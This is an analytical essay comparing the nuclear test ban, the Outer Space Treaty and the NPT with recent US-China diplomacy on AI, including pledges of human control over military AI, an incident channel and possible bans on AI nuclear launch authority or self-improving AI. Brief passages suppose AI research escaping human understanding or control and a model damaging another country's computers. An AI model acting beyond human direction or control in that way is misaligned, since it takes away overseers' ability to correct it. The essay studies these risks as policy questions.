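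The sealed stations did not lead to a comprehensive ban, because Washington still wanted inspectors. Through informal contacts, scientists could work out a technical option that neither government had to endorse until it chose to, but they could not make either government accept it. Soviet participants also needed official permission to travel, so their American colleagues could rarely be sure whether they were hearing a private opinion or a message from Moscow. The idea of placing instruments on Soviet soil returned in 1986, when a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

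Cooperation on the safety of the weapons themselves was more delicate. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines American nuclear safety assistance to the Soviet Union, Russia and China. A country benefits when its rival's weapons can't be set off by accident or by a rogue officer, but Ding finds that the decision to help depends on how complex the technology is. Engineers can share a simple idea openly, because the other side can build its own version from a description. Complex technology requires long, detailed exchanges between specialists, who may give away secrets about their own weapons. Governments permit such exchanges only when they have some trust in the people on the other side.

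The permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a weapon, was at first simple enough that American officials could describe the principle in the early 1960s without handing over a design. Later safety systems were built deep into the warhead, so explaining them meant discussing how the warhead worked. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked closely together on warhead safety and security. Contacts with Chinese laboratories were newer and more limited, and they collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of espionage.

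Safety may therefore not always be the easiest place for rivals to start cooperating. By Ding's reasoning, American and Chinese developers could easily share a rule that a person must approve certain actions, or a general method for testing a model. Sharing a detailed test of whether a model can break into computer networks would be harder, because an attacker could learn from the test and the results would show how capable the model is.

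### American and Chinese steps on AI

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither country had announced any plan to let a machine decide, so they gave up little by making the promise, and it included no way to check compliance.

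A broader pledge was less successful. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a text that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command and careful testing. The United States and China declined, although both had endorsed a vaguer call for responsible use at the first of these summits in 2023.

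Their next steps were bilateral. American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements, which match almost phrase for phrase. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". Beijing wrote "AI" and "in November", as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the agency's first notice of the deal.

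The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work has a longer history and moved faster. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another in Shanghai later that month at which the two militaries reviewed how they had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Like the test ban, those rules let each side see whether the other is complying, because the crews can observe each other whenever their ships or aircraft meet.

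The hotline memorandum of 1963 was modest, but its annex specified the circuits, equipment and encryption. Few details of the AI channel were public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

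Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstanding between two systems that would keep competing. Exchanging general testing practice is at the easy end of Ding's range, so it is a plausible place to start.

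### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but his wording varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring both to "any military decisions" that AI makes and to a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might allow the drone to choose without human involvement as long as a general had approved the campaign.

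China's account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or report that Trump agreed. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, noticed the same gap and asked whether human approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether each strike would need it.

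| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel on "super intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel on "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, or at least in major operations | AI in general to remain under human control |

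The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent may have described a real exchange that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have made a general remark by Xi sound more precise than it was. The published accounts don't show which. Either way, the commitment is weaker than the one from Lima, which covered less but which both governments put in writing.

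Trump also said that week that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But in a speech at the regional summit the same week, he rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two statements are compatible if he means to accept informal understandings with Beijing but refuse international rules. The United States had also tightened its chip export controls three days before the meeting.

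Nothing in this record appears to bind either government. As of 28 November, neither had explained how the military understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

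Even a signed version would build trust slowly, because a rival can't see whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved the software's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments define which decisions humans must make. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. American and Chinese officers could go through such scenarios together without revealing how their systems work, and each side would learn what the other means by human control.

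### What an incident channel would need from companies

The incident channel could produce better evidence than the military pledge of whether China keeps its promises. If a Chinese model damaged American computers and Beijing promptly warned Washington, Washington would have seen China keep a promise even though doing so was embarrassing. If Washington received no warning and traced the damage to China on its own, it would have evidence that China had broken its promise.

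However, a government can only pass on what it knows. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, point out that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information such a channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not require them to tell a regulator or set a deadline for doing so.

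The American government also has little capacity to find out for itself. According to Lee and Hedlin, its main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year, while British developers released one.

China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad power over technology companies, and its internet regulator has recently required safety tests and protections against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share supervision, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records.

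The 1963 hotline did not face this difficulty, because the two governments owned the missiles and each leader could ask his own officers where they were. In 2026 a president might learn of an AI incident from a company's announcement, or from the victim. Lee and Hedlin therefore want Washington to require testing of frontier models and set rules for outside auditors, and want Beijing to give technical bodies a defined role in supervision. Neither government needs the other's consent for these steps, so both could begin while a binding and verifiable agreement is still years away.

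## Banning nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone relied on them

A week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. American and Soviet diplomats had agreed on the text beforehand, although neither country could look inside the other's satellites. The Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding in 1967. Neither superpower had ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and both had better ways to deliver one. The orbital ban is the closest nuclear precedent for banning a use of AI before governments come to depend on it.

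### Starfish Prime

On the night of 8 July 1962, the United States launched a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb from Johnston Island and exploded it 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, was part of a military series to learn how nuclear explosions in space would affect missiles, satellites and communications. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, the sky turned green and then deep red, hundreds of streetlights went out and burglar alarms rang.

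The damage in orbit lasted much longer. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt of radiation, which wore out the solar cells of satellites that flew through it. *The Cosmic Bomb* (Buono, 2025) counts at least six damaged satellites, including Britain's first and a Soviet one. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) puts the number at eight of the 24 then in orbit. Soviet tests did harm too. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, one above Kazakhstan fused 560 kilometres of telephone line and started a fire that burned down a power station.

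Starfish Prime is less closely connected to the Outer Space Treaty than Porteous suggests in tracing the treaty to that test. In spring 1962, before the test, Canada's foreign minister had already proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. The treaty would not have stopped the test either, because Article IV forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the American rocket never entered orbit. Nuclear explosions in space are instead forbidden by the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Starfish Prime did show that a single bomb could damage every country's satellites, which matters a great deal now, though it mattered little to military planners in 1962.

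### How Washington gave up inspection

President Eisenhower proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of space in 1960, on condition that the UN could verify it. The Kennedy administration at first kept the same condition. In May 1962 Kennedy ordered a committee of officials from several agencies to work out the US position for negotiations about space. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), singled out the need to protect satellite reconnaissance. The government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the spy satellites, secret until 1992. Any rule that let Americans search Soviet spacecraft for bombs would also have let Soviet inspectors near those satellites.

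Officials also doubted that inspectors could find a small warhead before launch, and the United States could not detect one already in orbit. The committee unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose a separate ban.

Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case or could sometimes accept a declaration and monitor the other side with its own equipment, a question the committee had not fully examined. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected to the second option. They argued that a ban would hamper American space programmes, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and give the Soviet Union time to develop an orbital weapon in secret while the United States complied with the ban. Yet the Chiefs also opposed accepting inspection in this case, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among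 Committee of Principals*, a record of a 1963 meeting.

Kennedy overruled them on 2 October 1962. A month earlier his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, had announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. American officials approached Moscow two weeks after Kennedy's decision. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington replied that the United States would have to remove its bases from Europe and Asia as well. The Cuban missile crisis then interrupted the discussions.

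The idea of a ban revived through a private conversation in September 1963. Igor Usachev, a Soviet diplomat, told Raymond Garthoff, the State Department official who had served as the committee's secretary, that his government had been "very wary" of demands for inspection. Garthoff said that the United States would make none, and Gromyko soon proposed the ban in public. Soviet fear of inspections may therefore have delayed the agreement even after Washington had stopped asking for them.

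At the 8 October meeting, the Americans still had to decide what form the promise should take. Kennedy wanted a General Assembly resolution sponsored by other countries, because it would not be binding and would not need a vote in Congress. Secretary of State Dean Rusk described this as starting at the bottom of a ladder of obligations.

General Barksdale Hamlett, representing the Joint Chiefs, wanted the text to say "weapons of mass destruction" so that the United States might one day put small nuclear weapons in orbit. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the Pentagon apparently had anti-satellite weapons in mind. Rusk refused, saying that the United States had better stay out of the arrangement if it could not say plainly that the phrase covered all nuclear weapons. Hamlett gave way, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution by acclamation on 17 October.

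### Why a few hidden bombs would not have mattered

American analysts had been studying bombs in orbit since 1946 and had mostly concluded that they made poor weapons. A missile in a silo can be ready to fire at its target all day, but a bomb in orbit is out of reach of any particular target for most of the day. Suppose, for illustration, that a bomb circles the Earth 16 times a day, passes close enough to its target on only three of those orbits, and has a five-minute window on each of the three to begin its descent. It is then ready for 15 minutes a day, or about 1% of the time. Keeping one bomb always within reach of that target would take at least 96 satellites.

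An attacker who chose when to strike could manage with fewer orbiting bombs, but would still need enough to destroy many targets at once. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made this point at a press conference in November 1967. He said a single orbiting bomb would be "of no value" to the Soviet Union because the United States had roughly 40 bomber bases (Pentagon transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967).

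Counting satellites could therefore replace much of the need for inspection. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told the October 1963 meeting that the arrangement depended on the small number of objects in orbit, and that the appearance of 100 to 500 would be a reason to worry. American trackers could not tell what a satellite carried, but they could see a force large enough to be dangerous. Wiesner opposed Hamlett's exemption because a fleet of lawful nuclear-armed satellites would have concealed unlawful ones, making a partial ban harder to monitor than a complete one.

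Kennedy still hedged by giving top priority in August 1963 to Program 437, a ground-launched missile with a nuclear warhead that could destroy satellites. But it needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Planners also considered putting radiation detectors on a small spacecraft that would approach foreign satellites, but that project never flew a mission.

Some people thought the ban was a mistake. Thomas Schelling, a leading American theorist of arms control, suspected its supporters of "intellectual laziness". Bombs in orbit would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they might deter one. A preventive ban can rule out a stabilising technology along with the dangerous ones. In this case the loss was probably small, because missile submarines were already hard to find and deterred attack better.

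Washington also gained tacit Soviet acceptance of spy satellites, which it valued more than the option of putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Soviet diplomats had long called the satellites a violation of sovereignty, but by the summer of 1963 they had largely stopped, partly because the Soviet Union had begun to fly its own. Buono considers this acceptance Washington's biggest gain.

### The drafts of 1966 and the right to visit

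The prospect of Moon landings led the United States and the Soviet Union to turn the resolution into a treaty. A Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon in February 1966, and American officials feared that astronauts might arrive before any law forbade their governments to claim territory there. Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80% of the treaty from the start, since both had copied from earlier resolutions and from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

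The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space. The United States quickly accepted the wider scope. Buono's *A Celestial Magna Carta* (2025) describes two other disputes that stalled the talks in August. The Americans wanted "full access at all times" to installations on the Moon, while the Soviet draft allowed visits on a reciprocal basis. The Soviet Union also demanded that any country hosting a satellite-tracking station for one member offer the same facilities to all. Rusk replied that he could open American territory but could not compel other countries to open theirs. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, also objected.

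The Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and in exchange the United States accepted reciprocity and reasonable advance notice for visits. The General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously on 19 December 1966, and the two superpowers and Britain signed it at the White House on 27 January 1967.

This trade produced Article XII, which grants a right to visit sites on celestial bodies. Critics at the time saw a loophole in the article's requirement of "reciprocity", because a government that never visited anyone else's base might claim the right to refuse visitors. The loophole remains untested because no country has built a base on the Moon.

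Senators noticed that the right to inspect did not extend to Earth orbit. At hearings in March 1967 they asked whether the United States could examine foreign satellites for nuclear weapons, and the administration said it could not. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina said the treaty would be a "scrap of paper" to the Soviet Union. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, conceded that Moscow could orbit a few nuclear weapons without the United States knowing, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

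### What the negotiators left out

The ban covered weapons placed in space but not missiles that only passed through it. This was its most important omission, because including them would have outlawed the main arsenals of both superpowers.

The treaty also permits conventional weapons in orbit, along with weapons fired at satellites from the ground. India called the omission of conventional weapons disastrous, and Mongolia warned that it would open the way for other arms. The superpowers wanted to keep these options. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the treaty would probably lead the United States to increase its military work in space, including research on anti-satellite weapons.

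Reconnaissance satellites stayed lawful because the Outer Space Treaty's requirement of exclusively peaceful use applies to celestial bodies, not to orbit. This helped make the rest of the treaty workable, because each superpower needed its own surveillance to watch for violations. A stricter treaty that banned military satellites would have removed the means of checking compliance.

### The weapon that stopped short of a full orbit

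The ban faced its first test two days before the signing ceremony, when the Soviet Union carried out the first fully successful flight of its fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). A normal intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls back. FOBS was designed to enter an orbit about 160 kilometres high, then fire a braking rocket before completing a circuit and drop its warhead on the target. It could evade American early-warning radars by flying low or coming from the south. Defenders could not tell where it would land until the braking rocket fired, about three minutes before impact.

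McNamara revealed the tests in November 1967 and played them down. The orbital path greatly reduced the weapon's accuracy and payload, so it could not reliably destroy missiles in silos. He thought its most likely targets were bomber bases, since aircraft need warning to escape. A new American over-the-horizon radar would restore about 15 minutes of that warning.

Whether FOBS broke the treaty depended on the meaning of "place in orbit". McNamara suggested that a weapon did not count if it came down before completing a circuit, though he said that sending one round the Earth several times would be a violation. Officials at NASA and the State Department thought FOBS was a clear breach. The physics supported their view, since the vehicle would have kept circling the Earth if its braking rocket had failed. A secret American paper of the mid-1960s, which the NRO released in 2015, had predicted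 that Moscow would argue that its orbital rockets were compatible with the 1963 resolution.

Washington also had a simpler reason not to call the tests a violation. Article IV applies to objects carrying nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union flew the system without them, keeping the warheads in separate storage until 1972. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council also warned that making accusations the United States could not prove would damage the treaty's standing worldwide.

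The Soviet Union stopped testing FOBS in 1971 and later abandoned it. A 1991 Russian military report attributed the slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which left little need to evade one. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that never entered into force, prohibited fractional orbital missiles by name. The Outer Space Treaty's wording had seemed clear to everyone when it was drafted in 1966, but within a year the governments involved were arguing about what counted as an orbit. The dispute did little harm because the weapon was not useful enough to justify a crisis.

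### The allegation of 2024

The second test is more serious. In 2024 Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, in violation of the treaty. Vladimir Putin denied it. Strictly, Article IV forbids putting such a weapon in orbit, not designing or building one on the ground, so Russia would breach it only if it launched the weapon into orbit with a warhead on board.

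In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to restate the ban and to urge states not to develop weapons designed to break it. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said the Council should oppose all weapons in space, but its own draft resolution to that effect did not get enough votes in May. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, adopted a resolution on the subject that December despite Russian objections. In September 2025 Porteous still described the treaty as giving its members no way to investigate, and no public evidence has shown a Russian warhead in orbit.

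Kennedy's advisers could accept a few undetected bombs because a few could not win a war, but that reasoning doesn't cover this weapon, since one bomb would be enough to attack satellites. Porteous cites a study by an American defence agency which found that a single small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable, within weeks or months, every satellite in low orbit that lacked special protection. About 90% of satellites are in low orbit, and most are commercial craft without much shielding. Counting objects in orbit no longer helps much either, because Wiesner would have worried at 100 and more than 48,600 are tracked today, according to Porteous.

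In 1963 the Pentagon apparently wanted to keep open the option of putting a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit, which is what Russia is now accused of pursuing. If Rusk had granted the exemption Hamlett wanted, Russia could now cite it.

Porteous wants states to announce launches that carry nuclear material and to let spacecraft fitted with radiation detectors inspect suspicious satellites. She argues that politics is now the main obstacle. The technical problem may be harder than she suggests, because radiation from a compact source falls with the square of the distance. A detector 100 metres from a satellite receives a hundredth of the radiation it would at 10 metres, and a government hiding a warhead would have no reason to let anyone come close.

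### When a preventive ban is possible

The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices become constraints. Space lawyers had a similar debate in the 1950s, when some wanted strict principles in place before anyone could act against them. Chester Ward, the American navy's chief lawyer, thought this as futile as writing a highway code without knowing what cars could do. In 1961 the Inter-American Bar Association endorsed a draft treaty that would have banned war in space forever, but the treaty was never adopted.

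The ban that succeeded was much narrower. Governments adopted it before anyone had deployed nuclear weapons in orbit, but after analysts had spent more than 15 years working out what such weapons could do. Governments negotiating limits on AI may not be able to act before deployment and also have that much analysis to draw on.

Agreement was possible in the 1960s because nuclear weapons in orbit had little value yet, no industry depended on them, and the drafters could describe the forbidden act in a sentence. The 2024 episode suggests that a ban without inspectors also requires that any violation small enough to hide be too small to matter.

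| Candidate | Little present value? | Clear forbidden act? | No dependent industry? | Small hidden breach harmless? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| AI authority over nuclear launch | Mostly | In part | Yes | No |
| AI that improves itself without human direction | No, and the value is rising | Not yet | Less each year | No |
| Training frontier AI | No | Yes, if states agree on a threshold | No | Depends on the threshold |

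### AI authority over nuclear launch

Of the uses of AI that might be banned, letting machines decide on nuclear war is the most similar to putting nuclear weapons in orbit. No company depends on income from such machines, and leaders have good reasons of their own not to hand over the decision. The machines could still have a little value, because a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might want retaliation to happen without them. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for that purpose.

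Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. He calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed on definitions or on how to hold anyone accountable. American, Chinese and Russian forces are adding AI to the systems that gather and sort information for commanders well before any launch order, so an officer could simply follow the software's advice without violating the principle.

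Negotiators could make the ban clearer by narrowing it. They might prohibit any system that can transmit a valid launch order without codes that people have entered by hand. This would not cover the biased advice that worries Kimball, just as the space treaty did not cover missiles, but engineers on both sides would know what it meant. Kimball suggests independent audits, regular reports by military officials, and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-driven actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

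Checking compliance would be harder than in 1963 because the evidence would lie in software inside command centres, where satellites cannot see it. A single violation by one country could be enough to start a war by mistake. Such a ban would have to rely mainly on each government's own wish to stay in control. That may be enough for a promise, but Kimball's audits would need more access than the nuclear powers have offered.

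The NPT's 2026 Review Conference, a periodic meeting of the treaty's members and the obvious forum for the problem, failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Kennedy's approach avoided such a forum at the start, as two governments agreed on a short text in private and others then sponsored it at the UN. The sentence that Biden and Xi both published in 2024 could serve as such a text, unlike the unwritten understanding of November 2026. Kimball would prefer a binding agreement among all the major nuclear powers, but the 1963 resolution came more than three years before the Outer Space Treaty.

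### Self-improving AI and frontier training

A ban on AI systems that develop their own successors without human direction would be easier to justify as urgent. Kimball reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, which might take AI development beyond human understanding or control. If they are right, governments have little time to ban the practice before it begins.

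Developers have a stronger incentive to automate research than governments had in 1963 to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Gilpatric could say that orbiting nuclear weapons was not a rational military strategy, and few experts contradicted him. AI developers are building automated research because they expect it to be faster than research by people. A ban would also be hard to define, because models already write code and help run experiments, and no obvious step separates a tool that suggests the next experiment from a system that chooses it.

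A drafter could ban only the final step and require a person to approve each training run for a new model. Developers would lose little while people still direct most of the work, but as the systems speed up, they would lose more by waiting for a person, and approval could become a formality. Orbital bombs did not become more attractive in this way after the ban. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for self-improving AI than it was for them, but developers would also be more tempted to break the rule later. One hidden project might be enough to do the damage, just as one nuclear weapon aimed at satellites might be.

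Frontier training as a whole fails the test more clearly. Companies and governments already value the models highly, and businesses, investors and armed forces have made plans that depend on better ones. A compute threshold could define what is banned, but the ban still wouldn't be preventive, because it would take away something its members already use and want more of. The history of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't show what they might accept in return, because nobody had built a business or a war plan around bombs in orbit.

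## What nuclear and non-nuclear states exchanged in the NPT

The NPT required countries to renounce a weapon that some of them were seriously considering, while five others kept theirs. This was a much bigger concession than agreeing to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, where hardly any government wanted them. In exchange, the nuclear powers promised civilian nuclear technology and disarmament. They kept their promise on technology much better than their promise on disarmament.

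### Why the superpowers wanted the same treaty

In February 1963 Robert McNamara gave Kennedy a secret study naming eight countries that might have nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Three were American allies and only China was communist, so for the United States, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons largely meant restraining friendly countries. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, describes the study in an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

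Both superpowers had learned that an ally with its own bomb is harder to lead. The Soviet Union helped China start its nuclear programme in the 1950s and cut off the aid in 1959 as the two governments fell out. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. After China's first test in October 1964, Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric to review American policy, and it urged him to do much more to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

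Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil but might still get them from an ally. The United States was then proposing a shared NATO nuclear force, the Multilateral Force, which would have put 200 missiles on 25 surface ships with crews from several countries, including West Germany. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. It hoped that a share in the force would satisfy the West Germans without giving them a bomb of their own, but Soviet leaders saw the force as a first step towards one.

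A dispute over a proposed shared NATO nuclear fleet held up the treaty for two years. The American draft of August 1965 prohibited transfers that would give another state or group of states independent power to use nuclear weapons, which left room for a fleet under an American veto. The Soviet draft a month later prohibited giving non-nuclear states any share in owning, controlling or using nuclear weapons. President Johnson had already stopped pressing for the fleet, and in late 1966 the negotiators found wording both sides could accept. Article I prohibits nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and Article II prohibits non-nuclear states from receiving either.

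Neither article mentions the American bombs already stationed in Europe under American guard. The United States told its allies that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, so they could keep hosting the bombs and discussing plans for their use. The Soviet Union knew of this interpretation and did not contest it at the time. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspection blank.

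### Collusion and consent

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers acted partly as a cartel. They could force unwilling countries to comply only by working together, since neither wanted to restrain its own allies while the other let its allies arm. But coercion takes a lot of resources, so they could sustain it only if most countries complied voluntarily in return for something. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that the first new nuclear powers caused inside each alliance. They also find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it.

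Coercion and the benefits of joining depend on each other, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a bomb is worth 6 to a country, punishment would take away 8, and joining the treaty is worth 1. The superpowers can punish only five countries. If five or fewer defy them, each is certain to be punished and ends up with 6 − 8 = −2, so joining is better. If 20 defy them, each has a one-in-four chance of punishment, and defiance is worth 6 − 2 = 4 on average. Defiance becomes the better choice once more than eight countries try it. If joining is worth 3 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 13. A fairly small benefit for every country that joins can therefore keep the same threat effective against many more defiant countries.

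The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks this account neglects the wider Cold War. In his contribution to *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany, and argues that the superpowers had to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. The record of the negotiations supports him on West Germany, since the fleet was the point on which the two drafts differed. But this doesn't refute the collusion argument, because a government can want a cartel for more than one reason. Applied to AI, Nuti's view implies that Washington and Beijing would first have to feel vulnerable to each other, while Coe and Vaynman's implies that each would have to regard advanced AI in third countries, including those closest to it, as a problem for itself.

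### What the other countries received

Most of what the nuclear states promised in exchange is in the treaty because non-nuclear states insisted on it. The superpowers' 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed making disarmament negotiations an obligation, and this became Article VI. The superpowers refused to promise anything specific, such as an end to nuclear testing or to the production of bomb material, so Article VI sets no deadline and lists no steps.

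Article IV, on civilian nuclear energy, was easier for the nuclear states to accept. The United States had been exporting reactors and training foreign engineers since Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953, and sellers wanted the business. But civilian help also brought countries closer to a bomb. Robichaud points out that Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of plants that could make bomb fuel. Under the NPT, suppliers offered countries some of the technology needed to build nuclear weapons in return for giving up those weapons.

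In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Article V also promised non-nuclear states the benefits of such explosions, at a price that excluded research costs. The technique proved dirty and uneconomic, and no country ever claimed the benefit. Negotiators may therefore be offering very little when they promise a share in the future uses of a young technology.

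American allies also received protection, though the treaty doesn't mention it. According to Robichaud, a country that wanted the protection of NATO or the Soviet Union had to forgo its own bomb. Hal Brands, another contributor to the 2017 forum, asks how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the guarantee and how much from the American troops stationed there. Countries outside the alliances got much less. In June 1968 the Security Council welcomed a statement by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would seek immediate Council action if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons, though any of the three could veto such action.

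For many governments, the most valuable part of the exchange was probably their neighbours' commitment not to have nuclear weapons. A country could give up the bomb more safely if its neighbours did the same and if it expected the superpowers to stop anyone who cheated. Brands reads Coe and Vaynman as saying that this expectation was crucial.

The non-nuclear states also obtained a time limit. The 1967 drafts would have made the treaty permanent, but Italy objected, and the final text set an initial term of 25 years. After that, a majority of the treaty's members would decide how long to extend it. The limit gave the non-nuclear states some power to enforce the nuclear states' other commitments, since they could refuse a long extension if the nuclear states had not met them.

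### India's refusal

India also wanted a treaty, but one that would require the nuclear powers to stop making weapons. In November 1965 it helped secure a General Assembly resolution saying that any treaty should strike "an acceptable balance" between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear countries. Indian diplomats counted the growth of existing arsenals as "vertical" proliferation and the spread of weapons to new countries as "horizontal" proliferation. In their view, a treaty that stopped only the horizontal kind would put the whole burden on countries without nuclear weapons.

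They also objected to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions by countries without nuclear weapons. V. C. Trivedi, India's chief negotiator, said in 1967 that such countries might tolerate discrimination in weapons, but he rejected an "atomic apartheid" in economic development. The treaty also left India's security problem unsolved. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, China now had the bomb, and an Indian envoy who toured Moscow, Washington and London in 1967 came home without a satisfactory security guarantee. India abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and it never joined.

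India's description of the treaty was accurate, since the obligations in Articles I to III are unequal. Refusing to join also suited India, because it left it free to test a nuclear device, which it did in 1974 and called peaceful. Defenders of the treaty usually argue that an equal one was not available, because neither superpower would have stopped making weapons in 1968. That explains why other countries accepted unequal terms for a time, but it is a weaker reason for accepting them permanently, which members had to decide whether to do in 1995.

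### The extension of 1995

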